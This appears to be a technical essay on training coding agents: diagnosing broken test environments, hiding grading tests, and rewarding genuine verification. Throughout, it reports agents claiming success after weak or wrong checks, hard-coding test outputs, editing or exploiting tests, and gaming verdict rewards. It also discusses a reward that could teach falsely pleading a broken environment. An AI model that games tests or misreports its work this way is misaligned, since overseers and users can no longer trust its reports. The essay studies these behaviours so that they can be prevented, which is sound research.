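When a test fails, the log normally shows the test's name and the failed assertion, such as `assert "5 March 2026" == "5. März 2026"` for the date routine. When the environment is broken, the log usually shows an error from an earlier stage and no result for the test. The first four examples below come from *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), and the others are typical signs.

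| Cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Missing Python package | `ModuleNotFoundError: huggingface_hub` |
| Missing system library behind an installed package | `OSError: PortAudio library not found` |
| Packages that need incompatible versions of Flask | `ResolutionImpossible` during installation |
| Missing setting for tests of a distributed program | `KeyError: 'LOCAL_RANK'` while the runner is collecting tests |
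| Absent service, such as a database | A refused connection |
| Missing credentials | An authentication error, often from a private package registry |
| No network | A failed download or an unknown host name |
| Timeout | Output that stops without a final count of passes and failures |
| Runner broken by the agent's edit | A startup error that passes through a file the agent changed |

Li and colleagues classified 904 failures of their own setup agent. Missing or incomplete dependencies caused 45.6% of them, and version conflicts caused another 17.5%. The 904 exclude 115 failures with external causes, such as network errors or unavailable credentials.

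The error message alone may not identify the cause. A refused connection can occur inside a test and look like an ordinary failure, and a `ModuleNotFoundError` may come from a misspelt import in the agent's patch. The agent can usually find out whether its patch is responsible by running an existing test on the original code in a fresh copy of the environment. If the same error appears, the patch did not cause it.

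The cause may also be many steps earlier. In one setup from *HerAgent*, the agent installed version 17 of the JavaScript runtime Node in its seventh command. The installation succeeded, but the version was wrong for the project, and the error appeared only at the fourteenth command.

Gao records a run that stops before its test as unknown. An agent may rewrite correct code if it treats an unknown result as a failure, or report a false completion if it treats the result as a pass. Scripts can also report a pass when no tests have run. After Gao removed npm, the package manager a helper script needed to run its tests, the script could still finish with "all tests clean" without running any.

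### When the agent's own edit stops the runner

In Gao's Django and pytest cases, the environment worked until the agent changed the code. Four attempts at the Django issue stopped the test runner from starting. The agent claimed a fix in one of them, and the other three ended without such a claim.

To find out whether the patches would have fixed the bug, Gao used Django's original function during startup and switched to the agent's version just before the tests began. Both tests then ran on all four patches, and every patch failed both. A pass in this setup would not have shown that a patch worked, because the code would still crash in normal use.

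In the pytest case, the agent had changed the mode of a file wrapper, which the issue was about, and had also deleted the return value that pytest needs at startup. Gao undid each change separately.

| Version | Test for the reported bug | Three regression tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | Pass |
| Reference fix | Pass | Pass |
| Agent's patch | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agent's patch with the return value restored | Fail | Pass |
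| Agent's patch with the mode change undone | Unknown | Unknown |

This agent did not claim to be finished. These cases cover only two issues, so they don't show how often agents break their own test runner.

A patch that stops the test runner from working should still earn no outcome reward, because the code is broken. But the agent needs to recognise that it should repair its edit rather than reinstall packages. Running an existing test before the first edit makes this easier, because the agent then knows that the runner worked before.

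### Building and validating training environments

If a broken environment prevents the tests from ever running during training, every attempt gets a reward of zero, and the task uses computing time without teaching the agent anything. If the environment breaks only some of the time, some correct attempts get zero, and training makes correct work less likely.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) describes a pipeline meant to remove both kinds. It starts from a container image for each programming language. An agent explores each repository and works out how to install it and run its tests. The pipeline then reuses those commands for every task from that repository. The image includes all dependencies, so the tests need no downloads.

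For each task, the pipeline runs the whole test suite without and with the reference fix. Like SWE-bench, it requires at least one test to go from failing to passing. Because that test passes with the fix in place, the environment must be able to run it. In compiled languages, the pipeline has to rebuild the program after applying the fix, or the tests would run the old version. It repeats the validation three times and drops any task whose results change.

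| Stage | Tasks | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Clear issue text | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Only 5.5% of the candidates survived. Broken environments don't account for all of the losses, because in some tasks the new tests may have passed before the fix too. But the pipeline tried to set up each repository only once, and more attempts would probably have saved many of the lost candidates. In a trial on 103 tasks known to be installable, the best configuration succeeded on 27.1% with one attempt and 62.7% with up to ten. Model calls for the single attempts cost about $1,900 in total, so ten attempts per repository would cost roughly $19,000.

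Other pipelines repair what fails validation. In *The Verification Horizon*, a building agent revises a faulty grader until it passes. A separate filter removes tasks whose tests do not match the instruction.

A repaired environment also has to work when rebuilt from scratch. In one experiment, Li and colleagues let their agent repair a running container but did not save the repairs to the setup script. The repaired container passed the agent's own checks in 66.7% of cases, but the script produced a working setup in a clean container in only 37.0%.

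*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) avoids old dependencies altogether by having models generate new projects, with container files and a single script per task that prepares the environment and runs the tests.

Both approaches favour projects that run cleanly in one container. Badertdinov and colleagues note that their approach excludes systems that need several services or external databases. An agent trained only on the remaining tasks will rarely see a broken environment, so it has little chance to learn how to handle one.

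### How often setup succeeds

In *EnvBench* (March 2025), the best method configured 6.69% of Python repositories and 29.47% of Java virtual machine repositories. In *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, July 2025), the agent OpenHands started from a bare Linux system and set up 38.9–57.4% of repositories and 20.0–53.3% of local databases.

Results from 2026 are mostly higher, but they depend heavily on what counts as success. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires the tests to run to the end but not to pass, so a bug in the project does not count against the environment. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter audit. A "prosecutor" model inspects the finished environment, runs the tests and some of the documented commands, and lists any setup faults with evidence. A "judge" then runs its own commands to confirm or reject each reported fault.

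| Study | Criterion | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues | Same fail-to-pass tests as a verified manual setup | 103 in ten languages | 27.1% in one attempt, 62.7% in ten |
| Zhou and colleagues, SetupX | Audit upholds no charge | 100 Python repositories | 92%, against 73% for Claude Code |
| Wang and colleagues, DeployBench | A chosen experiment from a research paper runs | 51 research projects | 7.8–51.0%, depending on the model |
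| Chen and colleagues, EnvPilot | Tests run to the end | 112 in nine languages | 75.0% |
| Li and colleagues, HerAgent | SetupBench's success command works | 54 repositories | 68.5–75.9% in single runs, 90.7% for the best of three |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current rates are probably higher. The single-run figures matter most to a user, but a training pipeline can use the best of several attempts if it can identify which one worked.

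A setup tool's own report is unreliable evidence that an environment works. Zhou and colleagues found that success rates based on three tools' own signals, such as a completed build, were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the audit's. With EnvBench's method, 90% of repositories passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed the audit. The audit's verdicts also come from a model, and SetupX has a similar verifier built in, which may have helped it in the comparison.

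### What to train when the tests cannot run

The agent should first try to repair the environment, up to a set limit. Li and colleagues allow 20 repairs per attempt. On one of their benchmarks, failed projects averaged 7.2 repairs and successful ones 2.1, so a long series of repairs is a sign that the approach isn't working. How the agent responds to an error also matters. In DeployBench, agents read the logs or changed the command after 52.9% of failed commands in successful runs, compared with 36.3% in failed runs, where they more often waited or retried.

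An agent cannot make some repairs from inside its environment. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the original cloud version of Codex had network access during container setup but not after the agent took over. The agent therefore could not download a missing package.

If the repair fails, the agent should run the best check still available. Suppose the test runner for the date routine won't start, but Python works. The agent can call `format_date` directly and look at the German date. That check could expose the reported bug, although it doesn't cover the rest of the project.

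The agent may report the weaker check as if it were the full one. In one DeployBench task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to prepare a machine to run a paper's language-model experiment. It tested the paper's library on a toy model and reported success, but it had not installed a package that the real experiment needed. Across the benchmark, the three strongest models chose to stop in 32 of their failed runs. In all 32, they reported success after running a meaningful check that was too weak or had the wrong target.

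The final report should therefore separate what the agent checked from what it could not check. For the date routine, it might read: "I changed the routine, and a direct call now prints the German date correctly. The project's tests did not run because the test runner could not start. I have not checked other languages."

OpenAI's addendum describes training that encourages Codex to admit when it cannot complete a task. In early testing, Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as editing code that did not exist. OpenAI then modified real environments and generated synthetic ones so that, for example, key files were missing or the container held a different repository from the one the task assumed. Reinforcement learning penalised results inconsistent with the agent's actions and rewarded the agent for correctly acknowledging missing resources, environment limitations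 and uncertainty. The agent correctly said it could not complete the task in 85% of synthetic test cases, up from 15%.

This is good evidence that training can change how an agent reports an impossible task. But the test cases were of the same general kind as the training environments, and OpenAI did not report how often the trained agent gave up on tasks it could have done. The result also doesn't show whether the agent would disclose that finished code was untested.

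### Pleading a broken environment

Rewarding an agent for reporting a broken environment can teach it to falsely report one when a task is hard. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and any report of a broken environment earns 0.3. The agent then earns more on average by reporting a broken environment on every task it would solve less than 30% of the time.

The reward should therefore depend on whether the plea is true. Let q be the probability, given what the agent has seen, that the environment really is broken, and p its chance of solving the task if it is not. A true plea earns r and a false one costs c. Pleading then pays only if:

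q·r > (1 − q)·(p + c)

With p = 0.3, r = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the agent should plead only when it is at least 62% sure that the environment is broken. Without the penalty for a false plea, 38% would be enough.

Deliberately breaking environments makes this reward practical because the training team knows which ones are broken. It can give the agent the same task in a broken container and an intact one, and reward a report that the environment is broken only in the first. The validation runs have already confirmed that the tests run in the intact container. For faults the team didn't introduce, it could adapt the prosecutor and judge from SetupX, with the judge trying to import the package or start the service that the agent says is missing.

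The judge should also rerun the tests in a fresh container with the original code. Otherwise an agent could break the runner, as in the Django case, and then earn a reward for reporting that the tests cannot run.

DeployBench gives little sign that agents already falsely report that they could not finish a task. Of 33 runs in which the agent chose to stop and reported only partial success, just one passed the hidden check. But those agents were not being trained on the benchmark, so they had nothing to gain from giving up. A failed run also does not prove that the obstacle could not be overcome. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini honestly reported partial success on an old storage system that would not compile with current libraries, but GPT-5.3-Codex got the same system working by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files.

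## Withholding the grading tests

Once the tests can run, the training team has to decide which of them the agent may see. For the date routine, the grading tests check a German date and a Japanese one. If the agent can run both, it learns within seconds that Japanese dates still come out in English and exactly what format the developers wanted. But it has no reason to come up with the Japanese case itself, and it could pass by hard-coding the two expected strings. If it can run neither, it has to work out what to check from the bug report, as it would for a real user.

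Withholding the grading tests gives even a plain outcome reward some power to encourage checking. When the agent can run those tests, they expose every error that could lose it the reward, so its own checks add nothing. When the tests are hidden, the agent can find those errors only through its own checks. In a rough calculation from the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured in terminal agents, about 68 of 100 first candidates are wrong, the agents' first checks expose about 42 of those, and the agents repair about 21. An agent that skipped those checks could lose those 21 successes.

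### Comparing hidden and visible tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared three levels of access to the tests on 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The tests were changed to contradict the issue. For example, a test might require the same German date to read both "5. März 2026" and "5 March 2026". An agent can pass such a test only by violating the instruction, and the prompt told agents to stop and report the conflict instead. When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it passed 54% of the tasks with contradictory assertions. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for the models compared, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented editing, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test.

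The near-zero rate partly follows from the setup, since an agent is unlikely to satisfy contradictory tests it has never seen. The drop in performance on solvable tasks is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean the code was worse. Some of those tests check details that aren't in the issue, which an agent can copy if it can read the tests.

Giving the models more feedback had a similar drawback. Allowing several submissions, with test results in between, raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on the solvable tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

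A team can also show some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tests of single features and withheld tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test uses all three in a single query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

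Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest agent would also show a gap. The study also had no runs without visible tests, so it shows how much a visible suite can overstate the quality of the work, but not how much of the problem came from letting the agent see the suite.

### Setting up a task with hidden tests

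Hiding the tests takes more than deleting a file, because the answer may be in several other places.

1. **Clear the workspace.** In a SWE-bench task, the snapshot predates the new tests, so there is little to delete. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, create tasks by cutting a working feature out of a project, so they also have to remove the feature's original tests, compiled files and cached copies.
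2. **Clear the history.** A repository's Git history may contain the fix. *LEGO-RL* (2026) put the incidence of agents reading it at 4.6–20.5% before introducing a defence, which was to collapse the history into a single commit while the agent works. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) instead disables Git commands and hides the repository's Git directory. The single commit seems better for teaching verification, because the agent can still use Git to undo its patch and see whether its test fails on the original code.
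3. **Block downloads of the fix.** The fix to an open-source bug is usually public. *LEGO-RL* uses a firewall whose rules change between the working and grading phases.
4. **Keep the project's ordinary tests.** The agent needs them to find out whether it has broken something, and they show how the project expects tests to look. For the date routine, an existing test of English dates stays.
5. **Restore the test files before grading.** The agent may have edited them, innocently or not. The grader puts the originals back, adds the hidden tests and runs everything. Cuadron and Gupta do this in a separate container that receives only the code the agent has committed.
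6. **Look for leaks.** Ye and colleagues have an agent search the finished environment for remains of the solution, and they reject a task if a reviewer confirms that the leak lets an agent skip the work.

### A perfect score without the product

Access to the tests can also change what the agent builds. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working data table written for the web framework React and asked it for a reusable library with the same behaviour in another framework, Angular. They scored the result with 222 browser tests whose code the agent never saw.

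The agent ran three times per condition with each model, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for 18 runs across three conditions. In the first condition, it had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run the tests while working and see each test's name and whether the test passed. The prompt for one of these two conditions included an instruction to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal, while the prompt for the other omitted that instruction and some other guidance.

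A browser test needs a page to open, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. An agent could therefore pass by putting features such as sorting in the demo instead of the library. Ma and colleagues inspected four parts of each library (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) to see whether the demo used them.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with an unused or missing library part |
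|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In another GPT-5.5 run, the product was a single 1,758-line demo file with no library, yet the agent reported that it had implemented standalone table components. To confirm that a demo didn't use part of its library, the researchers replaced that part's code with a function that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after this change. The same change to a library that the demo used made 12 of the 29 fail.

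Access to the grading tests also led agents to write fewer tests of their own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access and none in its six runs with access. But the tests it wrote were unit tests, which never clicked on anything. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided that the unit tests covered the logic, and the library it delivered failed 33 of the 222 browser tests. No agent in any of the 18 runs decided on its own to try the product as a user would.

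With the tests visible and the warning in its prompt, Claude delivered a working library and a perfect score all three times, which is better than any run without access. The grader also made the shortcut possible. For the runs without access, Ma and colleagues built the demo themselves and connected it to the agent's library, so code hidden in a demo would have earned no points. But they had to adapt each demo to the agent's design afterwards, which would be harder for thousands of training tasks. The study covers one task and involved no training, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is or whether training with visible tests would make it a habit.

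### What hidden tests teach without a reward for checking

In 2026, Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 tasks with an outcome reward that depended only on hidden tests. The average number of distinct checks the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late in training. A repeated command counted once, so the agent could not raise the figure by running the same test again.

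The increase carried over unevenly to benchmarks outside the training set. It was from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench, from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench Pro, and only from 0.93 to 0.99 on ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs.

These counts don't show whether the checks could have failed. They also leave out some of the most useful checks, because a check that exposes an error normally comes before the last edit. A comparison of attempts at the same task by the same version of the model gives better evidence. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Task difficulty cannot explain this difference, though it could explain why failed attempts contained more tests in the other studies. The checks may not have caused the whole difference, because an attempt that is going well may leave more room for checking.

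Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, looked at the content of the checks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts, using a reward with partial credit:

R = (requested checks passed) / (all requested checks), or 0 if any regression test fails

An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25, and one that meets all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns nothing. After training, the model solved 43.4% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features, up from 31.0%. Its median run there fell from 150 steps to 98.

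They then read pairs of runs on tasks that only the trained model had solved. One task required default parameter values in both anonymous functions, `func(a = 1)`, and named ones, `func f(a = 1)`. The original model wrote code that handled only the anonymous form, and all its tests used that form. The trained model started from the named-function example in the specification and then tried other variants.

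Another task required a solver for a two-dimensional physics problem, with no reference answers available. The original model assumed the problem was one-dimensional and produced test data under the same assumption, so its test could not expose the mistake. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, then derived the input that should produce it. That check exposed an instability, which the model fixed before submitting. For a decompression program, the trained model had no compressor available, so it wrote one to generate test files.

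These are the substantive checks that training should produce, but the cases come only from tasks where the trained model succeeded and the original failed. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often either model checked this well across all tasks.

Neither study isolates withholding as the cause, because both hid the tests throughout and neither trained the same model on the same tasks with the tests visible. In CodeMidas, the agent also learned to explore more, increasing its searches and file reads before the first edit from 27.2 to 40.1, and it may have checked its work better because it understood the code better. Mehta and colleagues link the better tests to the hidden graders. This is plausible, but they inferred it by matching behaviours to features of the tasks and did not remove a feature to see what changed.

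### When the tests require what the instruction left out

The main objection to hidden tests is that they can penalise correct work. In the earlier example of an unknown locale, the agent's code printed "2026-03-05" where the developers had chosen an error message. If the bug report doesn't specify the behaviour, the agent's fix is reasonable but still scores zero, and training also penalises the agent's good German test. An agent that could see the developers' test would have produced the error message.

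Grading tests often reject reasonable fixes because they check details that the instruction leaves open. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in some detail, then ran the tests on them. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a fix that the audit judged reasonable. Models made that judgement, but two of the researchers also reviewed 45 suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that the instruction left the detail open.

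Benchmarks have the same problem. In OpenAI's audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforced particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for functions the description didn't mention. For one task, the developers had fixed three issues together, but the agent received the description of only one. SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements to its issues, yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, for this and other reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for a single space when the hidden test expected two.

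Dropping the tasks that the model never solves does not fix this. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found faulty tests in 74% of the never-solved tasks and 20% of the sometimes-solved ones. Faulty tests in never-solved tasks do little damage, because there is no training signal when every attempt fails. But sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests supplied about a fifth of the sets of attempts that produced a signal. In those sets, training can favour whichever attempts happened to guess the developers' choice.

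**Clearer instructions** are the most direct remedy. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to each issue without revealing the solution. On the repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Adding one sentence to a task raised its passes from zero to seven. But only 184 of 588 repairs passed both a second audit and a check for leaked solutions. Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt every specification without seeing the tests, then looked for missing requirements in the specifications that neither model could solve.

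The alternative is to change the tests. Ye and colleagues remove assertions that the instruction doesn't support, so a test can require a certain type of error but not the exact wording of the error message.

**Alignment filters** remove tasks whose tests don't match their instructions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two models whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had not seen the tests would pass. The filter flagged a task only if both models answered no. On held-out examples, it caught 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. One Django issue requires only that a date widget not crash on a huge year, but the test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0".

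When Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 rejected patches passed. When they forced the relaxation of tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of rejected patches passed, so some of the 61% probably passed only because the grading was weaker.

Cleaner tasks seem to train better agents. Models trained on 512 of Zhang and colleagues' audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on 512 original tasks of matched difficulty. Most of the difference between the sets came from replacing faulty tasks, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired instructions.

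Making hidden tests stricter has given mixed results. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) added checks that followed from the issue or from established public behaviour, and the model trained on them led at every matched step. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the known wrong patches but detected no change in scores on new tasks.

**Partial disclosure** is useful because some requirements are easier to state as a test than in words. Zhu and colleagues generate their projects from scratch, with tests so strict that an agent would rarely pass them without seeing them. They have the agent write its own verification scripts before it reads the tests, though they did not measure whether this order improves its checks. A team could also divide the tests by purpose, showing the agent those that fix names and formats and hiding those that try other inputs. For the date routine, the agent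 would see the German test, which specifies the full stop after the day, but would still have to think of checking Japanese dates itself.

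## Rewarding checks that catch errors

Hiding the grading tests gives an agent a reason to check its work, but an outcome reward still gives no separate credit for a good check. In the earlier example, attempt D's German test and honest report earned the same reward as attempt E's string test and false claim. A verification reward adds credit for the checks themselves, and its effect depends on what the agent has to do to earn it.

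| What earns the reward | Simplest formula | What it favours | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | b if the agent ran any test, otherwise 0 | Frequent test runs | A test with no assertions earns b |
| Writing a valid test | Tests that pass on the reference solution ÷ tests written | Correct expected values | A test that every program passes earns full marks |
| Rejecting wrong programs | Known wrong programs that fail the test ÷ all known wrong programs | Inputs and assertions that separate right from wrong | A test can reject correct programs too, or catch only the kinds of fault used in training |
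| Judging the work correctly | 1 if the agent's verdict matches the grader's, otherwise 0 | Accurate verdicts | The agent can always give the more common verdict |

Most real designs combine several of these.

### Rewarding test runs

Rewarding agents for running tests would reinforce what they already do. Before training, the 30-billion-parameter model that Mohsin and colleagues used ran tests in 92.1% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, but its median test contained no assertions. Rewarding test runs would produce more tests without assertions.

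Small rewards for good procedure can still help if the agent gets them only when its result is also good. Mohsin and colleagues add a small reward for reproducing the bug before editing and for editing a plausible place, but only when the patch is correct or the test gets a positive verification score. When they dropped that condition, the share of issues solved on the first attempt fell from 43.0% to 41.1%. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar condition. A separate model scores the tester's reasoning steps, and the tester receives that score only if it predicted the correct output and its test exposed the bug. Loosening this condition did not reliably improve results and, according to the paper, invites reward hacking, because the scoring model may behave unpredictably on text unlike its training data.

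### Rewarding valid tests

A test is valid if a correct program passes it. The earlier test was invalid because it expected "5 März 2026", without the full stop after the day. An agent that trusts an invalid test may try to fix code that was already correct, so it makes sense to reward validity.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ReVeal*, trained a model to solve competitive-programming problems in alternating turns. The model writes a program, then writes test cases, each with an input and an expected output. An interpreter runs the program on those cases, and the model uses the results to write its next program. The tests from each turn earn

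r_ver = (tests that pass on the reference solution) ÷ (tests written in that turn)

This formula does not include the model's own program. During training, the system also discards invalid tests before running the rest on that program. In actual use there is no reference solution, so the model must rely on whatever tests it writes.

A model can exploit r_ver by writing easy tests, which are the safest way to earn it. An example copied from the problem statement scores 1, whereas four demanding tests with one wrong expected output score 0.75. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) found a related trade-off in models without special training. Their ordinary tests tended to have correct expected outputs but exposed few errors. When asked for a test that would break faulty code, the models chose better inputs but more often got the expected output wrong.

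ReVeal partly offsets this through the way it assigns credit to turns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each piece of text can receive credit for every reward that comes after it. The first program would then earn credit for the validity of the tests that follow, and the model might gain by writing a trivial program that is easy to test. Jin and colleagues prevent this by calculating a separate return, meaning the total reward credited to a turn:

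return of a program turn = r_gen of that program

return of a test turn = r_ver + r_gen of the next program

For the first program, r_gen is five times the share of the ground-truth tests it passes. For each later program, it is five times the increase in that share over the previous program. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the ground-truth tests, the model writes four tests, three of them valid, and the second program passes 80%.

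| Turn | Own reward | Turn-level return | Return if all later rewards counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.75 |
| Tests | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Second program | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Every turn also receives credit for the final outcome, which depends on the last program's ground-truth pass rate and on whether the output follows the required format. The reward for a program therefore rises only with its correctness. Fitting the program to the model's own tests doesn't increase it, and neither does deliberately writing a poor first program to make the next improvement larger. The reward for tests includes the next program's improvement, so a test that exposes an error can receive more than a trivial one if the model then fixes the error.

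The measured benefit of these rewards was small. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 33.9% after reinforcement learning to write a single answer without tools. It scored 37.5% after training in the ReVeal loop with only the outcome reward, and 38.0% with the turn-level rewards added. Nearly all of the gain came from letting the model write, run and revise code. The last half-point may be chance, and it cannot be attributed to r_ver alone because the comparison also added rewards for intermediate programs.

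During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, faster and more steadily than with the outcome reward alone, but trivial tests would also raise that share. When its tests were valid, the model judged its programs correctly more than 85% of the time. This suggests that many of the tests were useful, although the figure also depends on how many of the programs were correct.

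### Rewarding tests that reject wrong programs

To reward a test for telling right from wrong, the training system needs programs it knows to be wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, get them from the model being trained. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and ground-truth tests determine which of the programs are correct. Each of the model's own tests then earns:

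- plus the number of wrong programs that fail it, if every correct program passes
- minus the number of wrong programs that pass it, if any correct program fails

Suppose ten of the 16 programs are wrong. A test that accepts all six correct programs and rejects seven of the wrong ones earns +7. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones earns −4. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything earns 0.

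The paper compared this with a simpler reward of 1 for any test that all the correct programs pass. Wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time under the simpler reward and still passed them 36.5% of the time under the full reward.

The wrong programs used in training can also become too easy as the tester improves. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had a separate model write new solutions and kept those that passed the tester's latest test but failed the full suite. It used ordinary failed solutions rather than deliberately planted bugs because planted bugs might teach the tester to look for unrealistic faults. The reward had three equal parts, for using the required format, giving a correct expected output and making the wrong program fail. The tester could earn the third part only if the expected output was correct. A trivial valid test therefore still earned two-thirds of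 the maximum. The trained 7-billion-parameter tester exposed the bug with a valid test 37.0% of the time, compared with 16.2% for an earlier tester of the same size trained by imitation.

Mutants are a cheaper source of wrong programs. In *MIST-RL* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues train a model to write tests one after another, and each test earns credit only for mutants that the earlier ones missed:

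- α × (quality of the assertions) + β × (weighted number of newly killed mutants), if the test kills at least one new mutant
- a penalty that grows with the length of the suite, if it kills none
- a larger penalty and an immediate stop, if the test fails on the original code

This removes the incentive to repeat the same assertion with a slightly different input. On HumanEval+, the trained 8-billion-parameter model killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests. An existing test-writing model of the same size killed 45.5% with an average of 7.6 tests.

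*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler base score, 0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference code) + 0.8 × (share of mutants killed). A suite that doesn't run scores zero. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, earns no reward, because an assertion such as `f(x) is not None` can execute most of a function while checking almost nothing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends rewarding coverage as well as execution results when exploration matters, as in fuzzing, which tries unusual inputs to find crashes. For an agent deciding whether its fix is right, rewarding coverage would again encourage tests like the string test.

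Both of these methods show the model a correct implementation, so it can work out the expected values from the code. An agent fixing a bug has only the bug report and the buggy code. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) trains a tester in that situation. The tester sees the bug report and the buggy repository, and the training system runs its test on the buggy code, the reference fix and up to eight other patches already labelled as correct or incorrect.

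| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes without a valid submission | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the buggy code or fails on the reference fix | 0 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct patches that the test accepts and the share of incorrect patches that it rejects. A test that accepts all three correct patches and rejects three of five incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8, so its reward is 0.5. The string test gets no reward because it passes on the buggy code, and a test that rejects everything gets none because it fails on the reference fix.

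The tester wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix for 22.2% of issues before training, 39.6% after imitating a stronger model and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made little progress without the imitation stage, probably because the untrained model often made invalid submissions or received zero reward on every attempt at an issue, which left little to learn from.

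Tao and colleagues then used the tests to guide a separate repair agent. The agent received the test result for each patch and could revise its code but not the test. Without any test, it solved 61.2% of the SWE-bench Verified issues. Tests from the untrained model lowered this to 57.3%, and tests from the trained model raised it to 64.1%. A bad test can therefore be worse than no test if an agent revises its code to satisfy it. After the repair agent was also trained, it solved 72.6% with tests and 68.3% without them, though writing tests and revising the code took extra computation.

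Even good tests of this kind can be too narrow. When GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the tests and repaired the code, the tests added 4.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Each submission targeted one behaviour, and issues in SWE-bench Pro often require several.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

An agent that decides when its task is finished is also giving a verdict on its own work, so a team might reward that verdict directly. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In the paper, a model receives a competitive-programming problem and someone else's solution. It can run code to test the solution, and must then say whether a judge would accept it.

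In the training data, 85% of the solutions were wrong, so a model rewarded only for correct verdicts could earn most of the reward by calling every solution wrong. The model's training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate examples stayed between 56% and 58%. It also checked less, as its average number of tool calls per solution fell from 4.9 to less than one.

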